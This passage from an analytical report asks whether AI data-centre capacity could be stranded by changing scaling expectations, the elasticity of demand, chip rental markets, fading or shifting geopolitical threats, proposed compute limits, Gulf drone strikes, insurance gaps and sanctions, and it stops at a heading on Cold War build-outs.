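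Cheaper computing at quiet hours would help with the mismatch between when computing is available and when people want it. Pilot projects in northern and central China have shown that data centres can move non-urgent work to hours when wind and solar power are plentiful, according to Yicai's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). This uses cheap power but leaves some chips idle when power is expensive.

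China's latest energy plan gives the government another reason to keep building inland. Ma (2026) argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that Beijing now sees computing as a way to use surplus wind and solar power, and notes that the largest clusters are in the regions that waste the most of it. But a data centre uses little electricity when its chips are idle. If officials choose sites for their spare power without first finding customers, both the data centres and the surplus power could go unused.

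## Can new expectations about scaling leave data centres without work?

The Chinese training centres that lost customers after DeepSeek's cheap model appeared lost them because the customers changed their minds about how much computing they needed. The centres' chips still worked, and no new rule prevented their use. Much larger sites elsewhere could lose work for the same reason, because developers order data centres long before they know how much work there will be, or what kind.

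### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a measured pattern in how a model's error falls as its developer uses more computing to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues tested how badly models predicted the next word fragment in text they had not seen. The error fell as a power of the computing used:

error ∝ computing^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. Cutting the remaining error by another 11% takes ten times as much computing again. Halving the original error takes about a million times as much computing.

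The pattern holds only if developers use the computing well. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. With the same computing, a model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, did better. A better method can therefore improve the results expected from any amount of computing and make an existing plan for a larger cluster look wasteful.

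A developer also has to estimate how much a lower error is worth, which the scaling law doesn't predict. Suppose its last model cost $1 billion to train and the next will cost $10 billion, for an error 11% lower. If the developer expects the better model to bring in an extra $20 billion, it orders the cluster. If it expects only $5 billion by the time the cluster opens, it no longer has a reason to train the model there, even though the error would have fallen as predicted.

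Rivalry makes builders value small gains more. They may be right to, since a small fall in average error can come with a large improvement on hard tasks. But they can change their minds in a week, while a data hall takes a year or more to build.

### Three changes and what each would strand

The chips in a training run exchange results after every step, so one slow link delays all of them. Users aren't waiting for responses during training, so the site can be wherever land and power are cheap. Inference doesn't need a huge linked cluster, but it does need a good connection to outside networks.

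Extra computing may start to produce less progress. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that larger training runs were giving leading developers smaller gains than they had hoped. A developer that believes gains are shrinking will cancel its next giant cluster and may break up the one it has.

Alternatively, better software, smaller models or better training methods may achieve the same result with less computing. Whether this leaves any capacity without work depends on how much more AI people use once it is cheaper.

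Work can also move from training to inference. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave better answers when it used more computing on each question, so a developer can improve its product by running the model for longer as well as by training a larger one.

| Change | What loses most | What keeps most of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing buys less progress | The fast network in the largest clusters; half-built remote sites planned for training | Chips, which the owner can divide among inference customers |
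| The same result needs less computing, and demand rises too little | Every layer, starting with the oldest chips | Land and grid connections that other industries want |
| Work moves from training to inference | The fast network; remote halls with poor outside links | Chips with plenty of memory; well-connected sites |

A move towards inference puts remote sites at less risk than people often assume. Distance was not the main problem for the western Chinese sites. A program that works on a task for an hour can run almost anywhere. Some newer training also consists largely of inference, because the model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the graded results. Separate sites can share the work of generating those attempts.

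### How much computing does cheaper AI use?

Suppose engineers cut the computing needed for a task by a factor g, and the price falls by the same factor. Customers then buy more tasks. How many more depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is constant, the number of tasks rises by g^e. Total computing is the number of tasks multiplied by the computing per task, so it changes by:

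g^e × (1/g) = g^(e − 1)

With g = 10 and an elasticity of 0.7, customers buy five times as many tasks and total computing halves. With an elasticity of 1.3, they buy 20 times as many and total computing doubles. With an elasticity of 1, total computing stays the same. Economists call the case above 1 the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

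In the short run the number of chips is fixed, so rents have to adjust. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same chips stay busy only if customers buy ten times as many tasks. That requires the price per task to fall by a factor of 10^(1/e), where e is the price elasticity of demand. If e is 0.7, the price per task falls by a factor of 27 while the computing per task falls only by a factor of 10, so the rent for a chip-hour drops by 63%. If e is 1.3, the price per task needs to fall only about sixfold, and the rent rises by 70%.

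A chip that rented for $5 an hour would then earn about $1.90 in the first case and $8.50 in the second. At $1.90, it would be financially stranded, because repaying its cost would take $2.10 an hour, but it would still be worth running.

The formula is incomplete. It assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving and no more. In a price war, the price falls even if computing per task does not, so every extra task adds to total computing, and somebody sells at a loss. Elasticity also changes over time, because companies need months to write software that uses cheaper AI, and people can read only so many answers. Demand may also grow for other reasons. If new uses would have tripled demand anyway, an elasticity of 0.7 still leaves total computing 50% higher than before.

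It also treats all computing as interchangeable, which the experience of the Chinese training centres suggests is a mistake. A particular cluster can sit idle even while total use doubles.

### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 stated that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The report noted that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but it was far below what many investors thought a leading model cost. On January 20, 2025, the company released R1, which reasons at length before answering and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in several mathematics and programming tests.

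A week later Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day, erasing about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Shares in the American power producers Vistra and Constellation fell by 28% and 21%. Chip and power shares fell together, as one would expect if investors thought AI would need less computing overall, which in the formula means an elasticity below 1. Microsoft's Satya Nadella took the opposite view, citing Jevons.

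Nadella's prediction held up better. Carpinelli and colleagues show that American purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. Together, these rates put third-quarter purchases about 48% above their level at the end of 2024. The first-quarter growth is weak evidence because companies had ordered much of that equipment before January and some may have been buying ahead of tariffs, but these explanations are less likely to account for the third-quarter growth.

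Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept growing after DeepSeek released R1. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives it as $75.2 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended in April 2026. That was about twice the revenue in the quarter of R1's release. The review also cites a Goldman Sachs model that implies $765 billion of AI capital spending in 2026.

None of this proves that cheaper AI caused the growth, because companies also had better models to sell and feared falling behind their rivals. R1 was also an imperfect test of the effect of cheaper AI, because a model that reasons at length uses more computing per question even if each token is cheap. Computing per task therefore fell less than the headlines about training costs suggested, and part of the apparent gain in efficiency was a shift in computing from training to inference.

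### Microsoft's dropped leases

In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data-centre leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two landlords. In March they said that it had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. They took this as a sign that Microsoft had more capacity on the way than it expected to need. Because the reports came so soon after DeepSeek, they seemed to confirm that demand was starting to fall.

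But the analysts also gave a narrower reason: Microsoft had decided not to support some of OpenAI's additional training work, which could go to other suppliers. Microsoft kept its plan to spend about $80 billion on data centres that fiscal year. According to TD Cowen, Google took up some of the abandoned capacity abroad and Meta took up some in the United States, so that space was not stranded.

By November 2025 Microsoft was renting computing from neoclouds, including IREN, with which it had a five-year contract worth $9.7 billion. Nadella was by then complaining of chips "sitting in inventory" that he could not plug in (quoted in Zitron, 2026, *Where're All The AI Chips?*). The company had gone from apparent surplus to shortage in less than a year.

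A tenant may cancel a lease because it needs less computing, or because it wants the computing later, in another place or in a building of a different design. Outsiders can't tell which from the cancellation alone. Whether someone else takes the space, and at what rent, is more informative.

### What do chips rent for in late 2026?

Rents rose through most of the autumn of 2026 and then began to slip. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on reports by The Information and SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's H100 dates from 2022, and its newer Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300.

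| Chip | Rent per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 | Completed deals with neoclouds, mid-October |
| H100 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised rates, mid-October |
| H200 | $6.53 | Going market rate, late November |
| H200 | About $5 | SpaceX's asking price for early 2027 |
| Blackwell, small clusters | $10–12, down from $15–15.50 | SpaceX's asking prices, late November |

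Rows from different sources are hard to compare. The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed and differ mainly in memory, so the H200's rent is probably more than twice as high partly because the sources used different measures and dates, and not only because it is a better chip. Even the lowest rent is about nine times the running cost, so rents would have to fall a long way before owners had reason to switch off four-year-old chips.

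The monthly figures seem to disagree too. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that rental prices at smaller cloud companies rose in November by 4.4% for the older A100, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200. Parekh cites an index of completed deals in which prices fell by about 9% for the B200 from early November, by 16% for the H200, and by 24% for the B300 from mid-October. Both can be true for the B200, because a price that peaks in early November can average more than it did in October and still end the month lower.

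SpaceX had reasons of its own to cut prices. Either side can end its chip rental contracts with 90 days' notice, and large numbers of Nvidia's next chips will arrive in 2027. SpaceX cut the price of small clusters to about what big customers such as Anthropic already paid, removing the premium that small customers had paid because chips were scarce. It is also advertising about 50,000 H200s at 23% below the market rate because Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on them. At $5 an hour each, those H200s would still bring in up to $2.2 billion a year.

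Rents on long contracts are better evidence of what buyers expect. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI capacity could bring in $40 billion a year, or $40 million per megawatt. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that this figure matches rents on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million per megawatt a year. If a megawatt earns $40 million in its first year and averages $18.7 million over five, its rent must fall by about 40% a year. Buyers probably expect a somewhat slower fall, because part of the gap comes from discounts for large customers and from contracts signed when rents were lower, but few of them seem to think today's rents will last.

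That opinion has recently become more pessimistic. Rents on some long leases fell by 30–40% within a few weeks, according to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises reporting by The Information.

### Is demand for AI elastic?

The November figures from EconoTimes allow a rough estimate of elasticity. Customers used 79% more paid tokens than in October, at an average price 39% lower. If the lower price caused all of the extra use, the elasticity is:

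ln(1.79) ÷ ln(1/0.61) ≈ 1.2

That would be good news for owners of chips, but the result depends on how much use would have grown without a change in price. If it would have grown by 9% that month, the elasticity falls to 1, and if by 20%, to about 0.8. Spending had grown by 40% in October, so growth of that size for other reasons is easy to believe. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no seller cuts its prices. Use of two such models, from Tencent and DeepSeek, rose in November.

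Token counts do not measure computing either. Total computing rose by only 9% if the computing per token fell as much as the price, and by 79% if it did not fall at all. Higher chip rents in the same month suggest that demand for computing grew faster than the supply, at least from the smaller cloud companies in that sample.

Total spending on tokens rose by only 8%, which matters more to whoever has to repay the cost of the chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to free-to-download models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. An economist at Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, told Phillips that the heaviest corporate users of AI were slowing their spending the most. If a developer pays more for each chip-hour and charges less for each token, its margins shrink unless its chips produce more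 tokens per hour.

Phillips concludes that the industry is losing more and more money on what it sells. The two price indexes alone aren't enough to show this, because better software can raise a chip's output faster than the token price falls. But if the losses are real, they can't last long. Developers would have to raise token prices or rent fewer chips, and renting fewer chips would reduce demand for data centres.

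### Why are some chips dark in a shortage?

Amazon has been buying Nvidia racks before it has the power to run them. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), citing internal emails seen by Business Insider, reports that the company expected to receive about $5 billion of racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. Some of its American sites lack the electricity to run them, so Amazon keeps racks in warehouses. It used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre. One team complained that it had no clear forecast of when all of the racks would be installed.

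Amazon is taking delivery of about $3 billion of hardware a month, enough for roughly one 100-megawatt site. At Epoch AI's rate of 24 cents a year per dollar of hardware, each month that a $3 billion delivery spends in storage costs about $60 million. An Amazon spokesperson called the storage "best business practice", which it could be if the company would otherwise open a finished hall and wait half a year for chips.

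A chip needs power, memory, a network and a building to do useful work, so the scarcest of these limits how much computing a company can do. A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips and 90 megawatts of power can run only 60,000 of them at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, leaving 40,000 idle. If its customers want 80,000, the company is short of computing capacity even though it has idle chips. Buying more chips would only leave more of them idle, but the company would have reason to rent 20,000 that already had power.

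The scarcest part changes over time. In *The AI Bullwhip*, the investor Tunguz (2026) describes a shortage that began with AI chips in 2023, when an H100 rented for more than $9 an hour, and then moved to memory, ordinary processors, disks and finally buildings. Each shortage takes years to clear, and a buyer who secures one part early can wait a long time for another.

The number of dark chips worldwide is disputed. Zitron believes most of Nvidia's recent growth comes from chips that buyers will take years to install. He cites a Bloomberg report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts centre on AI chips. That figure weakens the idea that all of Microsoft's new capacity serves AI, but it doesn't show that chips are in storage, since Microsoft also runs a vast ordinary cloud business. The Amazon emails are better evidence, though they cover only one company.

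Warehoused chips are idle rather than stranded if they get power while they are still worth running. Keeping them in storage helps keep today's rents high, because only chips with power can be rented out. Once the stored chips get power, they and that year's new chips will compete with those already running, putting downward pressure on rents for everyone who rents out chips.

### Developers with chips to spare

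Other chips have power but no work. In December 2026 The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out computing capacity they had rented themselves. Faisal adds that one is a well-known company with tens of millions of dollars in monthly revenue, so the spare capacity does not come only from failing businesses. Developers signed long contracts to secure chips, and they pay for them even between training runs.

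A developer in this position will accept almost any rent, because it would otherwise be paying for idle chips. A modest number of sublets can therefore lower market prices. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* had already described a "sudden overhang of supply". Server makers were cutting prices and delivering sooner to clear their stock.

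Yet the same month, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that companies that rent computing and resell it were finding it harder to get enough, and that some had begun to buy their own chips. These companies serve users every day, so a cluster that is free for six weeks between someone else's training runs is of limited use to them. A contract may also forbid subletting, or the chips may be in the wrong place. Better brokers could fix some of this mismatch, and a growing market in sublets may be a sign that they are starting to do so.

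### What would a real turn in demand look like?

Falling rents alone don't show that customers want less computing, because supply is growing fast. Parekh cites a June JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. SemiAnalysis also expects the November export rule to send chips to the United States that would otherwise have served Chinese companies in Southeast Asia. Customers use more chip-hours when rents fall because supply is catching up, and fewer when rents fall because demand is shrinking.

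| Sign | If supply is catching up | If demand is turning | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours rented | Rise as rents fall | Fall along with rents | No complete public count |
| Chips with power but no customer | Few, and soon rented | Many, for months | Some sublets, while inference companies are still short |
| Tokens used | Rise strongly as prices fall | Barely rise as prices fall | Up 79% in November |
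| Spending on tokens | Keeps growing | Falls for several months | Up 8% in November, after 40% in October |
| Clusters that a tenant gives up | Another tenant takes them near the market rent | They stay empty or go at a deep discount | 50,000 H200s on offer at 23% below market |

The evidence so far makes supply catching up the better explanation. The main reason for doubt is the sharp slowdown in spending, and a single month is too short to settle the question. Anthropic may have given up SpaceX's H200s simply to move to newer chips, so whether another tenant takes them early in 2027 will be a useful test. If one takes all 50,000 at around $5, the chips will have lost some value but will still be in use.

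A distinctive sign of lost faith in scaling would be that developers stopped paying extra for very large linked clusters. The rent per chip in a cluster of 50,000 chips would then fall towards the rent per chip in a cluster of 500, even if inference kept both busy. Another sign would be that planned remote training sites lost tenants before planned sites near cities did.

Chip sales are a poor guide to demand for computing. Companies order chips long in advance, so Nvidia's revenue can keep rising for months after demand starts to fall. Orders can also fall sharply while demand is still growing. Suppose customers need 100 units of computing and their needs grow by 50% in a year, so builders order 50 units. If growth slows to 20% the next year, they need only 30 more. Orders fall by 40%, although customers are using more computing than ever. Supply-chain specialists call these exaggerated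 swings in orders the bullwhip effect. Shortages make the swings worse, because buyers who fear missing out order more than they need and cancel later.

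## What if the threat that justified the capacity fades or changes?

A government that buys computing capacity because it fears a rival may keep it for years at a loss, whereas a company that rents AI chips gives them up when they no longer earn their cost. The government may later drop the capacity because relations have improved or because it has started to fear something else. How much capacity this could strand depends on how much of it governments pay for and who else would want it.

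### How much capacity depends on a threat?

Computing for military and intelligence work depends most directly on a threat. Its total size and budget are secret, but some contracts are public. In 2022 the US Defense Department signed cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, together worth up to $9 billion. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government agencies, including for secret work. That capacity is about 2% of the 56 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis counts in the United States. The $50 billion is Amazon's own money, and the government has not promised to repay it.

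Data centres on federal land are mostly private. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and invited companies to build data centres and power plants there. It didn't set a total capacity. The companies pay for the data centres and can serve ordinary customers, though they can't sell the land.

Sovereign computing is capacity that a government wants on its own soil and under its own laws. The European Union has promised up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip and Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, all five would draw 750 megawatts and cost about $33 billion. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that construction had not begun, more than a year after the announcement. France has announced €109 billion in AI investment commitments. India offers data-centre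 operators a 20-year tax holiday that could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than $500 million.

The Gulf states' plans are larger. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants a 5-gigawatt campus, and its first gigawatt will cost $30 billion. Saudi Arabia aims for 3.4 gigawatts by 2034 at a cost of $77 billion, according to the technology news site DIGITIMES. That is about $23 billion per gigawatt, roughly half Epoch AI's figure, so the Saudi budget may not cover all the chips.

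Commercial capacity is far larger. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion in 2026, mostly on computing they will use themselves or sell to other businesses. Although these companies often talk of a race with China, their customers pay them for other reasons.

| Capacity | Who pays | What the payer fears | Who might use it without the threat |
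|---|---|---|---|
| Classified and defence | Military and intelligence agencies | A rival's armed forces and spies | Other government agencies |
| Private sites on federal land | Cloud and AI companies | Losing customers to competitors | The same companies |
| Sovereign | Governments, state funds and private partners | Losing access to foreign AI | Ministries, universities and local companies |
| Other commercial | Cloud and AI companies and their lenders | Losing customers to competitors | Existing customers |

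### Relations improve

If relations between the United States and China improved, Congress could cut spending on defence computing fairly quickly, because it approves most of that spending a year at a time. The government can also end most contracts at its own convenience, paying the supplier for work already done but not for expected future profit. A company that had built a secure data hall for one agency would bear much of the loss. The chips inside are often standard models with other uses, but few commercial tenants would pay extra for the guards and shielding.

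Sovereign programmes would be less affected, because many guard against an ally cutting off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The risk of another such order would remain even if Washington and Beijing made peace. A binding American promise of access might remove that risk, and a finance ministry could then reasonably ask why it was still paying for its own data centres.

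A country with a sovereign data centre can still depend on foreign developers for its AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a foreign model running on local chips falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it. A government that loses those updates can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download, but Chinese companies now lead in these. If tensions eased, American allies could use Chinese models more easily, which would help keep their local chips in use.

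Some companies would gain from better US-China relations. Nvidia might sell more chips in China, and landlords in Johor might get their Chinese tenants back. The UAE cut AI ties with China in return for American chips, and it could lose its advantage if Washington let more countries buy the same chips on easier terms. Its campus would still work but would face more competition.

Whether AI capacity would be stranded if the threat behind it faded is largely untested. The best-documented cases of idle or cancelled capacity had other causes, such as speculative building in China, export rules in Malaysia or a lack of power at Amazon. The Next Web treats OpenAI's pause of a large British project as an energy problem. US–China rivalry has not eased for long during the AI boom, so the lack of a clear case is weak evidence of what would happen if it did.

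### The rival falls behind

By some measures China is already far behind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it will make 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026. They also estimate that it had 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, compared with about three quarters in the United States. But estimates of Chinese chip production vary widely. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei aims to make 600,000 of its top chips in 2026. That is less than a quarter of what Huxiu estimates SMIC can make for all designers.

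American spending has kept rising despite this lead. The companies may be building mainly for their customers, or they may fear what China could do later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress that China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and could power every chip it can plausibly make. So a year or two of Chinese chip shortages probably wouldn't persuade Washington that the race was over.

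If Washington decided that it had won, it might withdraw fast permits and other favours, but the companies would still compete with one another. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a leaked 2023 Google memo arguing that AI developers had "no moat", meaning no lasting protection against being overtaken. An American developer would therefore have reason to keep buying chips even if every Chinese competitor had given up.

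The losing side has more to worry about. By December 2025 OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 chips, as many as each European gigafactory is meant to have, while the European Commission was still preparing its call for proposals. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the cost of leading AI development at a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. Over three years that is:

2³ = 8 times, to 3.5³ ≈ 43 times

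A cluster just large enough to train a leading model today will be far too small to train one three years from now, though it can still run finished models. So Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can realistically control inference, but not match the leaders' pace in training.

### The threat needs other equipment

A government may still fear the same rival but find that large training clusters are not the best defence. Cyber-attacks are an example. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers whom it linked to the Chinese state used its coding model against about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. But such campaigns have mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, and a country can fix many of these without owning an advanced model.

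Defenders can use AI too, but they may need little computing capacity to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, at a cost of about £65 per attempt. A government could run a million such attempts against its own networks for £65 million, less than 1% of the likely cost of the five European gigafactories. This comparison leaves out the engineers who would have to repair whatever the tests found, and stronger models may cost more to run, but it suggests that defenders could be limited more by repairs than by chips.

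Countering other threats requires computing in a different place. Drones and vehicles may have to run small models on board, because an enemy can jam their link to a data centre. If a defence ministry moves its money from large clusters to on-board computing, the clusters' chips can still serve other customers. The ministry or its supplier would lose more on the fast networks and secure buildings than on the chips.

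### Governments limit AI development

In December 2026 members of Congress published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, require developers to limit either how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop those models. Computing is one such input. The draft is proposed US legislation, not an agreement between states, but it gives an idea of how a limit might affect data centres.

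A limit on AI development would reduce the need for training and research computing, but not for inference. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training and $2 billion on running models for users (inference). A strict limit that year would have affected most of its computing. Inference's share has probably grown since then, which would reduce the effect of a limit. Developers would move their spare chips to inference, and chip rental prices would fall unless demand for inference rose substantially.

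The draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. A chip installed the day it became law would earn about half of its lifetime total before the limits began, assuming its earnings fell by 30% a year over five years. Owners of buildings and grid connections would have more at stake. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost at once, so some development work could stop much sooner.

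Published treaty proposals go further. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, proposed an international agreement to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A 100-megawatt site with 72,000 such chips would reach the limit in:

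10²⁴ ÷ (72,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 35,000 seconds, or just under 10 hours

Under such a treaty, nobody would need a site that size for training. The proposal would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Large sites could keep running permitted models under monitoring, and might even take on work from small sites that were too costly to monitor.

How states limit computing matters a great deal to owners. If states capped the world's total computing instead of the size of training runs, nobody could add new chips, so existing ones would stay scarce and might rent for more. The losses would fall on the owners of half-built data centers and on companies that had already ordered chips for them.

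### The threat grows: attack, insurance and sanctions

A rising threat has already put data centres in the Gulf out of use. On March 1, 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the strikes as the first known deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centres. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

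Six months later, in September, Amazon said that it still could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities or to one of its three UAE zones, according to *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War* (Dalatey, 2026). A zone is a group of data centres that Amazon keeps separate from others nearby, so that a fire or power cut in one should not stop the rest. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones at once, which was more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand.

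These were general cloud sites, which Amazon opened in 2019 and 2022, not large AI training clusters. Equipment destroyed by a drone is lost rather than stranded, but undamaged halls in the same country can become stranded if their customers leave. Amazon advised customers to move to other regions, and most have re-established their operations there. Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment, but some customers may not want to move back.

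Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supports the US military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington helped make the sites targets by using them for military purposes. If so, a military tenant brings income but can make a data centre less valuable to its other tenants. Civilian tenants do not guarantee safety. In April Iran threatened the UAE's new AI campus, which is near an air base with American troops and whose planned users include ordinary companies.

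*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the UAE is changing its plan to put all 5 gigawatts on one 26-square-kilometre campus. The first gigawatt will probably still go there, with extra protection, while the rest is likely to be spread around the country, some of it underground. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned. Spreading the sites out makes them harder to destroy together but less suitable for a single large training run.

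The delay could cost more than the stronger buildings and air defences. If those protections added 30% to the cost of everything except the computing hardware, a 100-megawatt site would cost $420 million more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening an American site of that size 18 months late costs $877 million. They also find that such a delay would move the UAE from first to fourth among the ten countries they compare.

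Investors disagree about how much the war matters. An adviser quoted in The Nightly's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026) said that local investors were undeterred, while some international ones preferred to wait. One large private equity group was looking for Gulf data centres to buy now and sell later at a higher price. An owner who wants to leave may therefore find a buyer, though perhaps at a discount. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) predicted that Europe would gain as businesses stored data in more places, and that the UAE would stay active but look abroad for some sites.

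A lack of insurance could stop a project even if no drone reaches it. Lenders usually require borrowers to insure a site, and ordinary property policies generally exclude war. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* asks how companies will obtain war cover at this scale, and how a board can justify a ten-year commitment within range of missiles. Cover is limited even in safer places. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of the largest campuses may be uninsured, which would be $2.2 billion on a $4.4 billion site. The evidence so far suggests that insurance is becoming scarcer and more expensive, not that insurers are abandoning sites already in use. According to CSIS, the investment firm Brookfield still plans to go ahead with a $20 billion data-centre partnership in Qatar.

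Sanctions can make a data centre unusable without damaging it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Russian internet company Yandex lost the electricity supply to its data centre in Mäntsälä, Finland, and had to run it on diesel generators for a time. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian business. It kept the Finnish site, renamed itself Nebius and expanded the site for AI customers. Breaking with Russia was enough to save the site because its location and equipment were still useful.

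### Is it worse to build too little?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the greater danger is that democracies will build too little. A country that depends on foreign data centres could lose access in a crisis, and it can't stockpile AI as it can oil. They also argue that a clear democratic lead would make AI safer, because developers in a close race are under pressure to cut corners. Rostoum argues that governments should worry about shortage rather than a bubble, because demand for AI computing has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than efficiency has improved.

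The case rests on an asymmetry, since an unneeded data centre wastes money while a missing one might cost a country its security. Suppose a government pays for an extra 100-megawatt site in case of a crisis that has a 10% chance of happening. If the crisis never comes and nobody else wants a data centre there, the government loses about $1.1 billion. The site is worth building if:

10% × harm avoided > 90% × $1.1 billion

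The site would have to prevent about $10 billion of harm, or only $1.8 billion if peacetime customers cut the possible loss to $0.2 billion.

Nobody can measure the harm that one more data centre would prevent, so a supporter can always assume a figure large enough to justify building it. Chips bought today also age too fast to be good insurance against a crisis in 2032. A government worried about a distant threat would do better to secure power and land first and buy the chips later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly urge governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidising what they call a lucrative industry.

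Woodward and Rogoyski are more suspicious of the talk of danger. They argue that AI developers keep announcing small improvements and frightening capabilities because they need enormous sums to train models. Such announcements could lead governments to order more computing than they need. The incentive is real, but Woodward and Rogoyski do not measure its effect on orders, and a danger can exist even if developers exaggerate it. They also consider it increasingly important for states to have some AI capability of their own.

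Peacetime demand is a better test of whether capacity would be stranded than either side's account of the threat. Amazon's cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from customers who would still need computing if the US–China rivalry ended. The evidence of such demand is weaker for the European gigafactories. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest, but these were non-binding and came from groups that hoped to build or host the sites, so they are little guide to how many customers would pay to use the gigafactories.

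The UAE's plan depends heavily on foreign customers. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, a partner in the project, says the first gigawatt will be enough to connect every government agency and company in the country to the most advanced models. The full 5 gigawatts would be about 450 watts for each of the UAE's 11 million people, nearly three times the current American figure for all data centres. Most of the later capacity would therefore have to serve users abroad, who can choose a data centre farther from Iran.

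## How does AI capacity differ from earlier strategic build-outs?

During the Cold War, the United States built a computer network to stop Soviet bombers, a missile-defence site in North Dakota and three plants to enrich uranium for weapons. All of them lost their original purpose. The enrichment plants went on to make reactor fuel for decades, while the missile site flooded. In the late 1990s, private companies competing with each other rather than with a foreign power laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time, and much of it was later used. These cases help show which parts of an AI data centre would keep their value if the reason for building it went away.

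### SAGE and the Soviet bombers

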